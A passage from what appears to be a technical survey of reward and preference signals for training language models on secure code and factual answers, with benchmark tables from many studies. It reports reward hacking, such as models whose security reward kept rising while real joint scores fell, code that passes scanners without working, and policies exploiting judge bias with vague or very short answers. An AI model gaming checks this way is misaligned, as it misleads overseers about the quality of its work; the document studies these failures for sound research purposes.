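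Dai and colleagues found real cases of this. They asked a model to create files containing random numbers, and it wrote a working program with a security flaw. With CodeGuard+, a method that steers the model towards secure wording as it writes, the same model produced only the import statements and the first line of the function. A security scan would pass this incomplete program. In a small experiment in *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), a fine-tuned model answered 20 programming problems. The analyser Bandit flagged none of its programs, but none passed a single test and more than half weren't valid Python.

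Researchers often measured security on one set of tasks and function on another, which hides such failures. Even on the same tasks, separate percentages don't show how many programs are both working and secure. If 60% of programs work and 60% are secure, the share that are both could be anything from 20% to 60%. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *CWEval* to measure that share directly. It has 119 tasks with both kinds of test, and a program counts only if it passes both. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the same rule as its main measure, but notes that the rule hides partial progress on function.

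Dai and colleagues proposed a softer measure called SAFE. A program with a detected vulnerability scores 0, and any other program scores

$$\frac{e^{p}-1}{e-1},$$

where $p$ is the share of functional tests it passes. The four versions of `find_user` would score as follows:

| Version | Unit tests passed | Resists the injection | Strict joint score | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 2 | no | 0 | 0 |
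| Deletes semicolons | 2 of 2 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Sends the name separately | 2 of 2 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Always returns an empty list | 1 of 2 | yes | 0 | 0.38 |

SAFE gives credit to a nearly finished program that a developer could easily complete, but with so few tests it also gives credit to a useless one. The strict score is safer for deciding whether to use a program. Dai and colleagues tested four methods for making generated code more secure and found that many lowered the base model's joint performance.

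### Imitation against offline pairs

Yin and colleagues divide preferences about code by whether anyone can verify that a program is the best possible. They put correctness, security and freedom from "code smells" (signs of poor structure that a tool can flag) in the verifiable group. They put speed, simplicity and brevity in the second group, because a better program may exist that nobody has found. They predicted that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would be enough for the first group and that SFT followed by DPO would work best for the second. Security doesn't fit the first group well, because no scan can establish that a program has no security flaws.

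They trained six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The material came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with tests and human solutions. Yin and colleagues set aside 500 problems for testing. For the other 4,500, they added solutions from three larger models and kept the 120,833 solutions that passed every test. For security, they used an existing method to insert vulnerabilities into solutions, which gave 3,145 pairs of a vulnerable and a non-vulnerable program. SFT used only the better program in each pair, while DPO used both. The table shows the share of secure programs on CyberSecEval, a separate benchmark:

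| Model | Before training | DPO | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 77.4% | 80.9% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 75.3% | 76.6% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.2% | 71.9% | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 71.7% | 73.3% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 72.1% | 72.7% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 71.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% | 85.1% |

SFT raised the rate by about 14 points on average and DPO by less than 2. Adding DPO after SFT helped three models slightly and hurt the other three slightly.

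In the correctness test, each model made five attempts at each of the 500 problems. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 20.8% of them at least once before training, 27.0% after SFT, 25.4% after DPO and 25.8% after both. The gap between SFT and DPO is only eight problems, but SFT also scored higher than DPO on the other five models, by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

The evidence for the other half of the prediction is weaker. Yin and colleagues measured how often at least one of the five programs was both correct and faster than a reference solution. Adding DPO after SFT raised this rate for four models, but by no more than 0.4 points, or two problems in 500. For Magicoder, it fell from 21.0% to 18.4%. Among programs that passed their tests, however, the share that were faster than the reference rose for five of the six models, so DPO may have made working programs somewhat faster without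 producing more of them.

These results show that imitating good programs can work better than offline DPO, but Yin and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning, so the results don't show that pairs are worse than rewards for single programs. The DPO pairs also came from people and other models instead of the model in training, and in the mathematics experiments at Meta, stale samples alone lowered DPO's score by about 5 points. The vulnerabilities were inserted into puzzle solutions, so they may not resemble the mistakes a model makes when it writes, say, a login page.

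The security rate also doesn't measure whether the programs work. Llama 1B had the highest rate before and after training, although it solved the fewest APPS problems (1.4% before training and 6.2% after SFT). It may have been good at avoiding flaws, or it may have written simpler programs with less to attack.

### Pairs confined to the lines that matter

A vulnerable program and its repair are often identical except for a line or two. In `find_user`, only the query and the call that runs it need to change. An ordinary preference loss counts every token of both programs, so most of the training signal concerns text that has nothing to do with the flaw. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding*, restrict the comparison to the tokens that differ. They start from SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need a reference model, and compute

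$$\Delta=\frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_{t\in M^+}\log\pi(y^+_t)-\frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_{t\in M^-}\log\pi(y^-_t).$$

Here $y^+$ is the secure program and $y^-$ the insecure one, $|y|$ is a program's length in tokens, and $M^+$ and $M^-$ are the positions where the two differ. Each token's probability depends on the prompt and the text before it. The preference part of the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a target margin. A second term applies ordinary SFT to the secure program's remaining tokens to preserve the model's ability to write them.

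GPT-4o wrote the training data, about 10,000 pairs of insecure and secure Python programs with explanations. At first, CodeQL and Bandit found security issues in 37.4% of the programs that were meant to be secure. After GPT-4o revised its programs once using the analysers' reports, the share fell to 12.7%. Removing the pairs in which the "secure" program still had a detectable flaw hardly changed the results, perhaps because that program was still an improvement on its partner.

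The table shows results for Starcoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model. The first column gives the share of valid programs with at least one flagged issue on the SecurityEval benchmark. The second gives the share of correct programs on HumanEvalX, a general coding test.

| Training | Flagged as insecure | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| SFT | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| DPO | 31.8% | 38.4% |
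| Localized preferences, full method | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Full method without localization | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Full method without the SFT term | 8.0% | 27.4% |

As in Yin and colleagues' experiments, ordinary DPO added almost nothing to SFT. Localization cut the share of flagged programs by nearly two-thirds using the same pairs, which suggests that DPO's weak results come partly from its loss, not only from the pair format. Without the SFT term, the model looked even more secure but wrote far fewer correct programs. Hasan and colleagues explain that models trained this way can produce incoherent code that analysers don't flag.

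The full method also made some models write fewer correct programs. On Mistral 7B, it lowered the share of flagged programs from 27.4% after SFT to 14.7%, but the share of correct programs fell from 37.1% to 28.7%. The security results depend on CodeQL and Bandit, which had also helped to clean the training data. Security and function were measured on different benchmarks, so we can't tell from the table how many programs were both secure and correct.

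Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) provide a partial check in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*. They used CWEval's C and C++ tasks to test a baseline from Hasan and colleagues' work. On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the baseline raised the share of secure programs on another benchmark from 75.9% to 80.0% but lowered the joint score on CWEval from 28.9% to 23.1%. The same happened with two other models. The method's training data contained only Python, which made the C and C++ tasks a hard test.

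### Whether reward models prefer secure code

Pairs can also train a separate reward model for code. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested dozens of reward models on 991 pairs of programs that differed in security. Most of the pairs came from GitHub, where a developer had fixed a vulnerability and other developers had accepted the change. A reward model got a pair right if it gave the repaired program the higher score.

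| Reward model | Functional correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-32B | 73.7% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 79.9% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8% | 73.3% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 87.7% | 78.3% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 94.3% | 94.6% |

AceCodeRM is a specialised code model, but it did no better than chance on security. Training a policy against it would do little to favour the version of `find_user` that sends the name separately. The general chat reward models did better, but still ranked the vulnerable program higher in about a quarter of the pairs.

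Themis-RM shows that a model can learn this preference well from pairs. Paul and colleagues trained it with a Bradley-Terry loss on more than 350,000 code pairs, most of which came with an instruction specifying which quality to judge. It had an advantage in this test because many of its training pairs came from GitHub through the same selection process as the test pairs, although from other projects and earlier years. Models that reason in writing and then score one program at a time did much worse. R3 with 14 billion parameters, for example, got only 30.2% of the security pairs right. A result that far below 50% probably means that it often gave both programs the same score, which counts as an error.

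The test checks whether a reward model scores the more secure of two programs higher, so even a perfect result wouldn't show that the model can tell whether a single program is secure. The loss for Themis-RM includes a penalty that pushes the two scores in each pair to add up to zero. This gives the scores a zero point halfway between the two programs in a pair. If both are vulnerable, as with the original `find_user` and the version that deletes semicolons, the less vulnerable one will still tend to get a positive score.

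### Rewards for single programs

Several methods from 2026 give each program its own security reward and train on fresh samples. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to detect whether a program contains a given type of weakness. On four test sets, the model caught 81% of the vulnerable programs on average, but only 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. They then used this model to provide the security reward for GRPO.

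Wu and colleagues had no unit tests for their 24,000 training prompts. Instead they rewarded a program for resembling the one the model wrote before training. The total reward is

$$r=r_{\text{format}}+r_{\text{sec}}+r_{\text{length}}+r_{\text{sec}}\,r_{\text{length}}\,(1+s),$$

where $r_{\text{sec}}$ is 2 if the detector finds no weakness and 0 otherwise, and $s$ measures structural similarity from 0 to 1. The length reward is 1 if the program has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, and −2 if the difference is extreme. A correctly formatted program gets one more point. A secure program of similar length with $s=0.8$ therefore earns 7.6, an insecure one of similar length earns 2, and an empty program earns −3. Deleting everything is worse than leaving the flaw in place.

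The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, averaged over CWEval and CyberSecEval. The joint score rates each secure program by how well it works and gives insecure programs 0. ProSec is an earlier method that trains on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, and SafeCoder is based on fine-tuning.

| Training | Secure | Functional | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
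| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| Online reward model | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

The online method raised the joint score by 3.4 points and lowered the function score by about 1 point, while both older methods severely damaged function. But ProSec and the online method differ not only in format but also in their prompts, the source of their labels and the age of their samples. Most of the gain also came from CyberSecEval, where another language model judged whether programs worked. On CWEval, which runs unit tests, the joint score rose by only 1.4 points, and for another model, CodeLlama, it fell by 0.9.

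A reward for a whole program doesn't indicate which line made it secure. Quan and colleagues therefore use token-level rewards, a counterpart to the localized loss for pairs. A teacher model marks the tokens that implement a defence, such as a check on the length of an input, and each receives a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, it also sets a penalty, but the method spreads this evenly over the whole program, so the penalty doesn't indicate where the vulnerability is.

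They first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, then trained it with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of each token with a second network. These are the joint scores on CWEval's C and C++ tasks:

| Training | Joint score |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| SFT | 32.7% |
| PPO without token rewards | 26.9% |
| SFT, then PPO without token rewards | 30.8% |
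| SFT, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5% |

Ordinary PPO made the model worse, with or without SFT, so scoring single programs doesn't guarantee an improvement. With token rewards, the joint score rose by nearly 10 points, and the model did at least as well as before on two general coding tests. However, the test has few tasks. The scores are consistent with 52, in which case the whole gain would be five programs.

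Partial credit addresses a different problem, which is that a model learns nothing if all its programs fail. Sijwali and Saha give 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without errors, 0.6 for printing anything, and up to 1 for passing tests. They combine this with a security score from Bandit, weighting function at 0.6 and security at 0.4. A program that prints the same word for every input and triggers no warning can therefore score 0.76. After training, the share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% to 60%, and one program in 20 passed at least one test, compared with none before. Security stayed at 100% throughout, so the pilot can't show whether the security reward works.

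*SecureVibe* (2026) uses a stricter scale for agents that edit existing projects. A change earns 1 only if it passes both the functional and the security tests, 0.5 if it works but is insecure, and −0.5 if it fails both sets of tests. GRPO can therefore learn from a group in which some changes work but none is secure.

Le and colleagues varied only the security reward and kept the rest of the GRPO training the same, with half of the reward coming from unit tests. One reward used a static analyser and another used SecCodePRM, a model trained to score the security of code. The third came from their own system, FALCON, in which a language model writes attacks and fixed rules examine what the program does. The table shows the percentage of programs that were both functional and secure on tests the rewards didn't use, for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder:

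| Security reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Static analyser | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| Static analyser and SecCodePRM | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| FALCON and static analyser | 57.3 | 70.9 |
| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0 | 77.3 |

The training reward rose in all six cases. But for the 3B model, the joint score eventually fell while the reward from the static analyser or SecCodePRM kept rising, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Combining those two rewards didn't help, but adding attacks to either one did.

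*SecCodePRM* (2026) found that using its scores to choose among 20 programs for each CWEval task yielded more programs that were both correct and secure than ranking them by the generating model's own probabilities. Choosing from a fixed pool optimises a score much less strongly than training a model to maximise it.

All six runs scored single programs, so the wide differences between them come from the checker, not the format. None of these studies trained the same model in both formats on fresh samples scored by the same security checker, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for mathematics, so the poor results of ProSec and offline DPO are weak evidence against the pairwise format itself.

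Drawing more samples also competes well with this training. Kadam compared best-of-$N$ sampling, using a ranker based partly on a static analyser, with 66 published techniques for improving code at the same computing budget. Only one technique beat sampling on its main target by more than the margin of error, about as many as chance would produce, and 22 did worse. The security techniques reduced the number of flagged flaws far more often than they raised the share of programs that were both functional and secure.

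## Factual claims and when to say "I don't know"

When a model is unsure of a fact, it can decline to answer, an option that mathematics problems and coding tasks rarely leave open. Whether abstention is the better choice depends on how likely the model is to be right and how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer scores 2, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −2. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $2p-2(1-p)=4p-2$ from answering, which is positive if $p$ is above 50%. If a wrong answer scores −6 instead, the expected score is $8p-6$, and answering pays only above 75%. With scores of $r$ for a right answer, $a$ for abstaining and $w$ for a wrong answer, the model should answer when its confidence exceeds

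$$t=\frac{a-w}{r-w}.$$

A right answer ranks above abstaining, and abstaining ranks above a wrong answer. Comparisons that record only this order don't determine how confident a model should be before it answers, because they are consistent with any threshold between 0 and 100%. The developers of a pub quiz and of a drug-dosage service would collect the same pairs, although they need very different thresholds.

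This problem is separate from the missing zero point in Bradley-Terry scores. The threshold $t$ depends only on the ratio of two gaps between scores, which a Bradley-Terry model does estimate, so adding 5 to all three scores leaves $t$ unchanged. If judges prefer a right answer to "I don't know" 88% of the time, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer 88% of the time, both gaps are 2 and the threshold is 50%. If they instead prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer 99.75% of the time, the second gap is 6 and the threshold is 75%. But the gaps depend on how consistently judges choose, so the threshold wouldn't reflect how bad an error is. With a checker that never errs, the ratio of the gaps has no particular meaning.

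On a training question, an update can simply make the right answer more likely. The threshold matters on new questions, where the model can rely only on its own confidence. Training therefore has to teach a rule that works across many questions where the model is about equally confident.

### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, linked pairwise feedback to invented facts in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. He began with supervised fine-tuning, using an example that The Decoder reported, in which developers train a model to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. The model learns to state what it knows if it already has this fact from earlier training, but otherwise it learns to answer without knowing, and it may do the same on other questions. The people who write the training answers usually can't tell whether the model already has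 the fact.

Schulman proposed using fine-tuning to teach a model how to express uncertainty, and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. He saw OpenAI's reward model as an obstacle to the reinforcement learning step. The reward model predicted which of two answers was better but, according to The Decoder, didn't effectively indicate how much better or more correct that answer was. The threshold calculation makes this objection precise.

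Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated and extended Schulman's argument. He suggested a very high score for right answers, a medium-low score for abstaining and a strongly negative score for wrong answers, and warned that the balance is hard to get right. He also noted that if a model never produces "I don't know", reinforcement learning has no abstentions to reward, so some fine-tuning may have to come first.

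One commenter objected that, in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the fine-tuned model invented facts less often than the model after RLHF. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. The result counts against the idea that reinforcement learning alone stops models from inventing facts, but it is consistent with Schulman's complaint about the reward, because InstructGPT's reward model learned from comparisons.

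Later experiments support his point about fine-tuning. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the reference answers to factual questions and tested it on four benchmarks without giving it any documents. Before training, the model answered 32.1% correctly and 53.1% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. Afterwards, it answered 24.8% correctly and 75.2% wrongly, and never abstained.

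### Rewards that remove abstention

A verifiable reward can fail here too. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 60% of the time, and abstains 10% of the time. Under the drift penalty described earlier, the best policy multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If $\beta$ is about 0.46, a reward of 1 multiplies the probability by 9 and a reward of 0 leaves it as it was before rescaling:

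| Answers that earn the reward | Right | Wrong | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Right answers only | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Right answers and abstentions | 64% | 14% | 21% |

The first reward nearly eliminates abstention because "I don't know" earns as little as a false statement. The second preserves abstention and reduces errors by a further 3 percentage points, but it also reduces right answers by 15 points. On this question, the second reward is better only if an error does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

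The first reward gives $t=0$ in the threshold formula, so a model that only maximised its expected reward would always guess. The second gives $t=1$, so the model would answer only when certain. Pairwise comparisons have an advantage over the first reward because they can rank "I don't know" above a false answer.

Wei and colleagues compared a two-level reward with a three-level one, using GRPO for both. The two-level reward was 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and the three-level reward gave 0 for abstaining. They trained on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and a language model judged the answers. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG's test questions, with retrieved documents to consult:

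| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, two levels | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, three levels | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Adding the third level halved the errors but also lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with three levels abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with two levels was wrong nearly every time.

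GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, and this gives the model a 50% threshold for abstaining. In a group of eight answers with two right, five wrong and one abstention, the average reward is −0.375, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. With five right and two wrong, the average is 0.375 and the abstention becomes less likely. Training therefore favours abstention when the model's wrong answers outnumber its right ones. With only two reward levels, an abstention never scores above the group's average.

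A developer can move the threshold by changing the score for abstaining. Wei and colleagues tried three values, and the formula gives the threshold for each:

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They concluded that 0 is best, but their main measure subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, so it already gives errors and right answers equal weight. If an error counts three times as much as a right answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%, the last row scores best, with 3.1 against −1.6 for the middle row. Penalising abstention did poorly even under the weighting that should favour it. If an error counts only a third as much as a right answer, the first row scores 48.7 and the middle row 50.1.

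Teaching the model to abstain by imitation worked much less well. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none of them was right, and fine-tuned the model on the result. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, which were outside the training data, this model abstained 91.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-level reward abstained on 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

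### Long answers that are partly true

These scores require each answer to be marked right or wrong as a whole. Long answers usually mix true and false statements, which Schulman described as a further difficulty for reinforcement learning. The usual solution is to score individual claims, as FActScore does. For example, a language model splits the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won three Nobel Prizes" into three claims, about her birthplace, birth year and prizes, and checks each against retrieved documents. The first two claims are correct, and the third is false because Curie won two Nobel Prizes.

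The share of correct claims, or precision, is easy to raise by saying very little. VeriScore, a widely used measure, can correct for this by also counting the correct claims. If $S$ of an answer's $A$ claims have support, and a good answer should contain about $K$ correct claims, the score is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad P=\frac{S}{A},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right).$$

With $K=10$, an answer with nine correct claims out of twelve scores 0.82. An answer consisting of one true claim has perfect precision but scores only 0.18.

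A yes-or-no label for the whole answer is much stricter, because one false claim makes the answer wrong. If each claim is independently correct 95% of the time, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. At 70% per claim, fewer than one in a thousand 20-claim answers would be entirely correct. Almost every GRPO group would then contain only zeros, and the model could learn only from unusually short or cautious answers. The label also treats an answer with one wrong date the same as one that is false throughout.

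A graded score such as precision distinguishes between those two answers but rewards padding. An answer with 15 correct claims out of 20 has a precision of 75%. Adding 20 obvious truths raises it to 87.5%, although all five errors remain and the yes-or-no label would still be 0.

A preference pair can show that one long answer has a larger share of correct claims than another, but the chosen answer may also contain errors. DPO raises the probability of the whole chosen answer, including any false claims, relative to the rejected one.

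### Five ways of training one model

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared several of these signals on Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model. They selected real user requests that called for facts and collected up to ten web pages for each. The reward they propose is 1 if a larger model, Qwen3 32B, finds no contradiction between the answer and passages from those pages, and 0 otherwise. An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also earns 1.

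The other reinforcement learning runs used a judge's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10, or the share of correct claims according to VeriScore. For fine-tuning and DPO, Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt and scored their claims with VeriScore. They fine-tuned on the most factual answer. Each DPO pair combined two answers that differed greatly in factuality but by less than 10% in length.

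In the table, the long-form column gives the average share of incorrect claims on two benchmarks, and the short-form column gives the average share of wrong answers on two others. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model picks the tested model's answers over a fixed competitor's, with a correction for length. The last column averages scores on ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval.

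| Training | Long-form errors | Short-form errors | AlpacaEval | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO on factuality pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, judge's rating from 0 to 10 | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, share of correct claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, yes-or-no reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

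The judge's rating made long answers less accurate, but it measured overall quality, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of rating factuality on a scale. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. The share of correct claims, which is also a graded score, reduced long-form errors nearly as much as the yes-or-no reward. But it lowered AlpacaEval scores, because the model learned to write vague, safe statements or add irrelevant facts.

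The yes-or-no reward worked largely by making the model say less. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain. It abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. On PopQA, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and right answers from about 49% to 44%. When Chen and colleagues told the model to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

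The poor result for DPO is weaker evidence against pairs than it looks. DPO was offline, while all the reinforcement learning runs used fresh samples, and fresh samples had made a clear difference in Meta's mathematics experiments. The length rule may also have mattered. Chen and colleagues adopted it to stop the model from exploiting length, but it also meant no pair could teach the model to leave out half of its claims, which is how the best method reduced errors. They didn't try DPO with the yes-or-no labels because many prompts had eight answers with the same label. An online DPO run without the length rule would have been a fairer test.

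They also varied the reward, and these runs suggest that the number of reward levels doesn't fully explain the results. A yes-or-no reward with a cutoff at 50% correct claims still reduced answer quality. Counting only contradicted claims as errors encouraged true but less relevant statements. When the model that gave the yes-or-no verdict instead rated factuality from 0 to 10, the policy exploited that model's bias toward certain styles. The successful reward judged the whole answer by a strict standard.

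It also depended on the drift penalty, as the calculation with $t=1$ suggests. In one test with a penalty of 0.001, the model earned its reward with very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising the penalty to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with Qwen3 8B used 0.001 without this problem, so there is no single safe value. Chen and colleagues also stopped training when any general test fell by more than 10%, which helped preserve general quality.

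### A smaller gain in a later comparison

The yes-or-no reward did less well as a baseline in other hands. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, measured long answers on five benchmarks with the $F_1$ score, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.60 | 65.63 | 67.49 | 61.51 |
| Abstention on whole answers | 37.87 | 30.24 | 44.21 | 24.17 |
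| RL, VeriScore reward | 59.93 | 65.16 | 69.15 | 67.95 |
| RL, yes-or-no reward | 59.73 | 65.76 | 68.48 | 68.10 |
| Reliability labels | 63.23 | 69.11 | 73.05 | 71.79 |

The yes-or-no reward gained only 0.13 points on Qwen3 8B, the model that Chen and colleagues had used. The change of measure can't fully explain such a small gain. If a model keeps its correct claims and drops most of its false ones, precision rises, $R$ stays the same, and $F_1$ should rise clearly. But the biography score rose only from 39.90 to 40.05. The two runs must have produced models that behaved differently, perhaps because their prompts or drift penalties differed. The large gain for Llama shows that the reward can work on other models, but its effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the training setup.

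The second row shows why long answers need finer options than answering or abstaining in full. A model that refuses to write a biography because of one uncertain date also withholds the facts it would have gotten right.

Luo and colleagues instead teach the model to judge each step of its reasoning. They split every step into claims, check the claims against search results and label the step "reliable" if the share of supported claims reaches a cutoff. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or tone down whatever came from unreliable steps. In a check of 1,000 examples, rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the new answers contained only information from the original reasoning and answer. The model learns to write the reasoning, the labels and the cautious answer in sequence by imitating these examples.

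For Qwen3 8B, a second stage raised the score from 69.11 to 70.63. In this stage, the model wrote its own answers, and a stronger model supplied better probabilities for each token. The method needs neither preference pairs nor a reward, which suggests that detailed checks of individual claims can be more useful than a choice between two answers. But it also benefits from GPT-5's editing, which the reinforcement learning baselines did not have.

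### Repairing pairs with labels for single answers

Developers can also keep the pairs and add labels for whether each answer is factual. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who prefers a confident answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a plain "Canberra". The paper's method, F-DPO, starts with about 80,000 existing preference pairs and uses GPT-4o mini to label each answer as factual or not. If the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. The training set also includes answers with deliberately inserted errors, and it contains 45,000 pairs after rebalancing.

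F-DPO also gives extra weight to pairs of one factual and one false answer. Let $d$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. For these pairs, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(d-\lambda)\big).$$

Ordinary DPO is the case $\lambda=0$, where the push starts at half strength and weakens as $d$ grows. Chaduvula and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, so with $\beta=0.1$, for example, the push starts at almost full strength and falls to half only when $d$ reaches 100. The model therefore keeps learning from differences in truth long after it would have stopped learning from a difference in style.

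The table shows the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality:

| Model | Before training | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
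| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO increased errors in five of the seven models, as one would expect if annotators and judges tend to trust assertive answers. F-DPO produced fewer errors than DPO in every model, and fewer than the original model in all but one. The same model supplied both the training labels and the test scores, which probably inflates F-DPO's results. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, provides some independent support. On its multiple-choice questions with a single correct option, Qwen2.5 14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5%.

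These results suggest that a model can learn factuality reasonably well from pairs once a checker has corrected their order. But the correction comes entirely from labels for single answers, and F-DPO discards some of the information in those labels. If both answers are false, it still trains on the original preference, which makes one false answer more likely relative to the other. F-DPO also has no way to set a threshold for abstaining.

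Pairs may also fail to teach a fact when the true answer starts with a very low probability. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) paired true answers with false ones to which the model gave a high probability. It observes that DPO then mainly lowers the probability of the false answer, which is enough to reduce the loss. On Qwen3 8B, DPO alone lowered accuracy on PopQA from 16.3% to 13.1%, although it raised accuracy on a set of facts from Wikidata from 24.0% to 38.5%. Training directly on the true statements raised the two scores to 38.5% and 31.5% respectively. Combining both methods gave 48.6% and 47.6%, so the false answers were useful as long as another part of the loss taught the true ones.

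## Scalar ratings

If a rater gives one answer 2 out of 5 and another 1, a developer learns which is better and also that neither is good, which a pairwise comparison would not show. Whether the ratings provide any information about truth depends on what the developer asked the rater.

Most rating schemes ask about overall quality. A well-organised answer with one wrong date might get a 4, and so might a correct answer in clumsy prose, so the 4 doesn't tell the developer whether the answer is true. Asking about a single property, such as factual correctness, avoids this mixing, but the scale also needs levels that different raters would apply in the same way. "Fairly accurate" leaves room for interpretation. An anchored scale describes each level by something that a rater can check:

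| Rating | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The main claim is false |
| 1 | The main claim is true, but another claim is false |
| 2 | The answer contains no factual error |

Without anchors like these, nobody knows at which number answers stop containing errors, and the developer is not much better off than with pairs.

### Training on the number itself

A regression reward model learns to predict the rating. If $s$ is the rating of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual loss is the squared error

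$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2.$$

Suppose the two wrong products from the start of the report, 398 and 41, are rated 2 and 1, and a reward model scores them 7 and 6. The Bradley-Terry loss is 0.31, the same as for scores of 2 and 1, because the gap is the same. The squared error is 25 for each answer and reaches zero for both only when the scores are 2 and 1. Regression therefore determines both the level of the scores and the gap between them. Bradley-Terry training keeps widening the gap when the same answer always wins.

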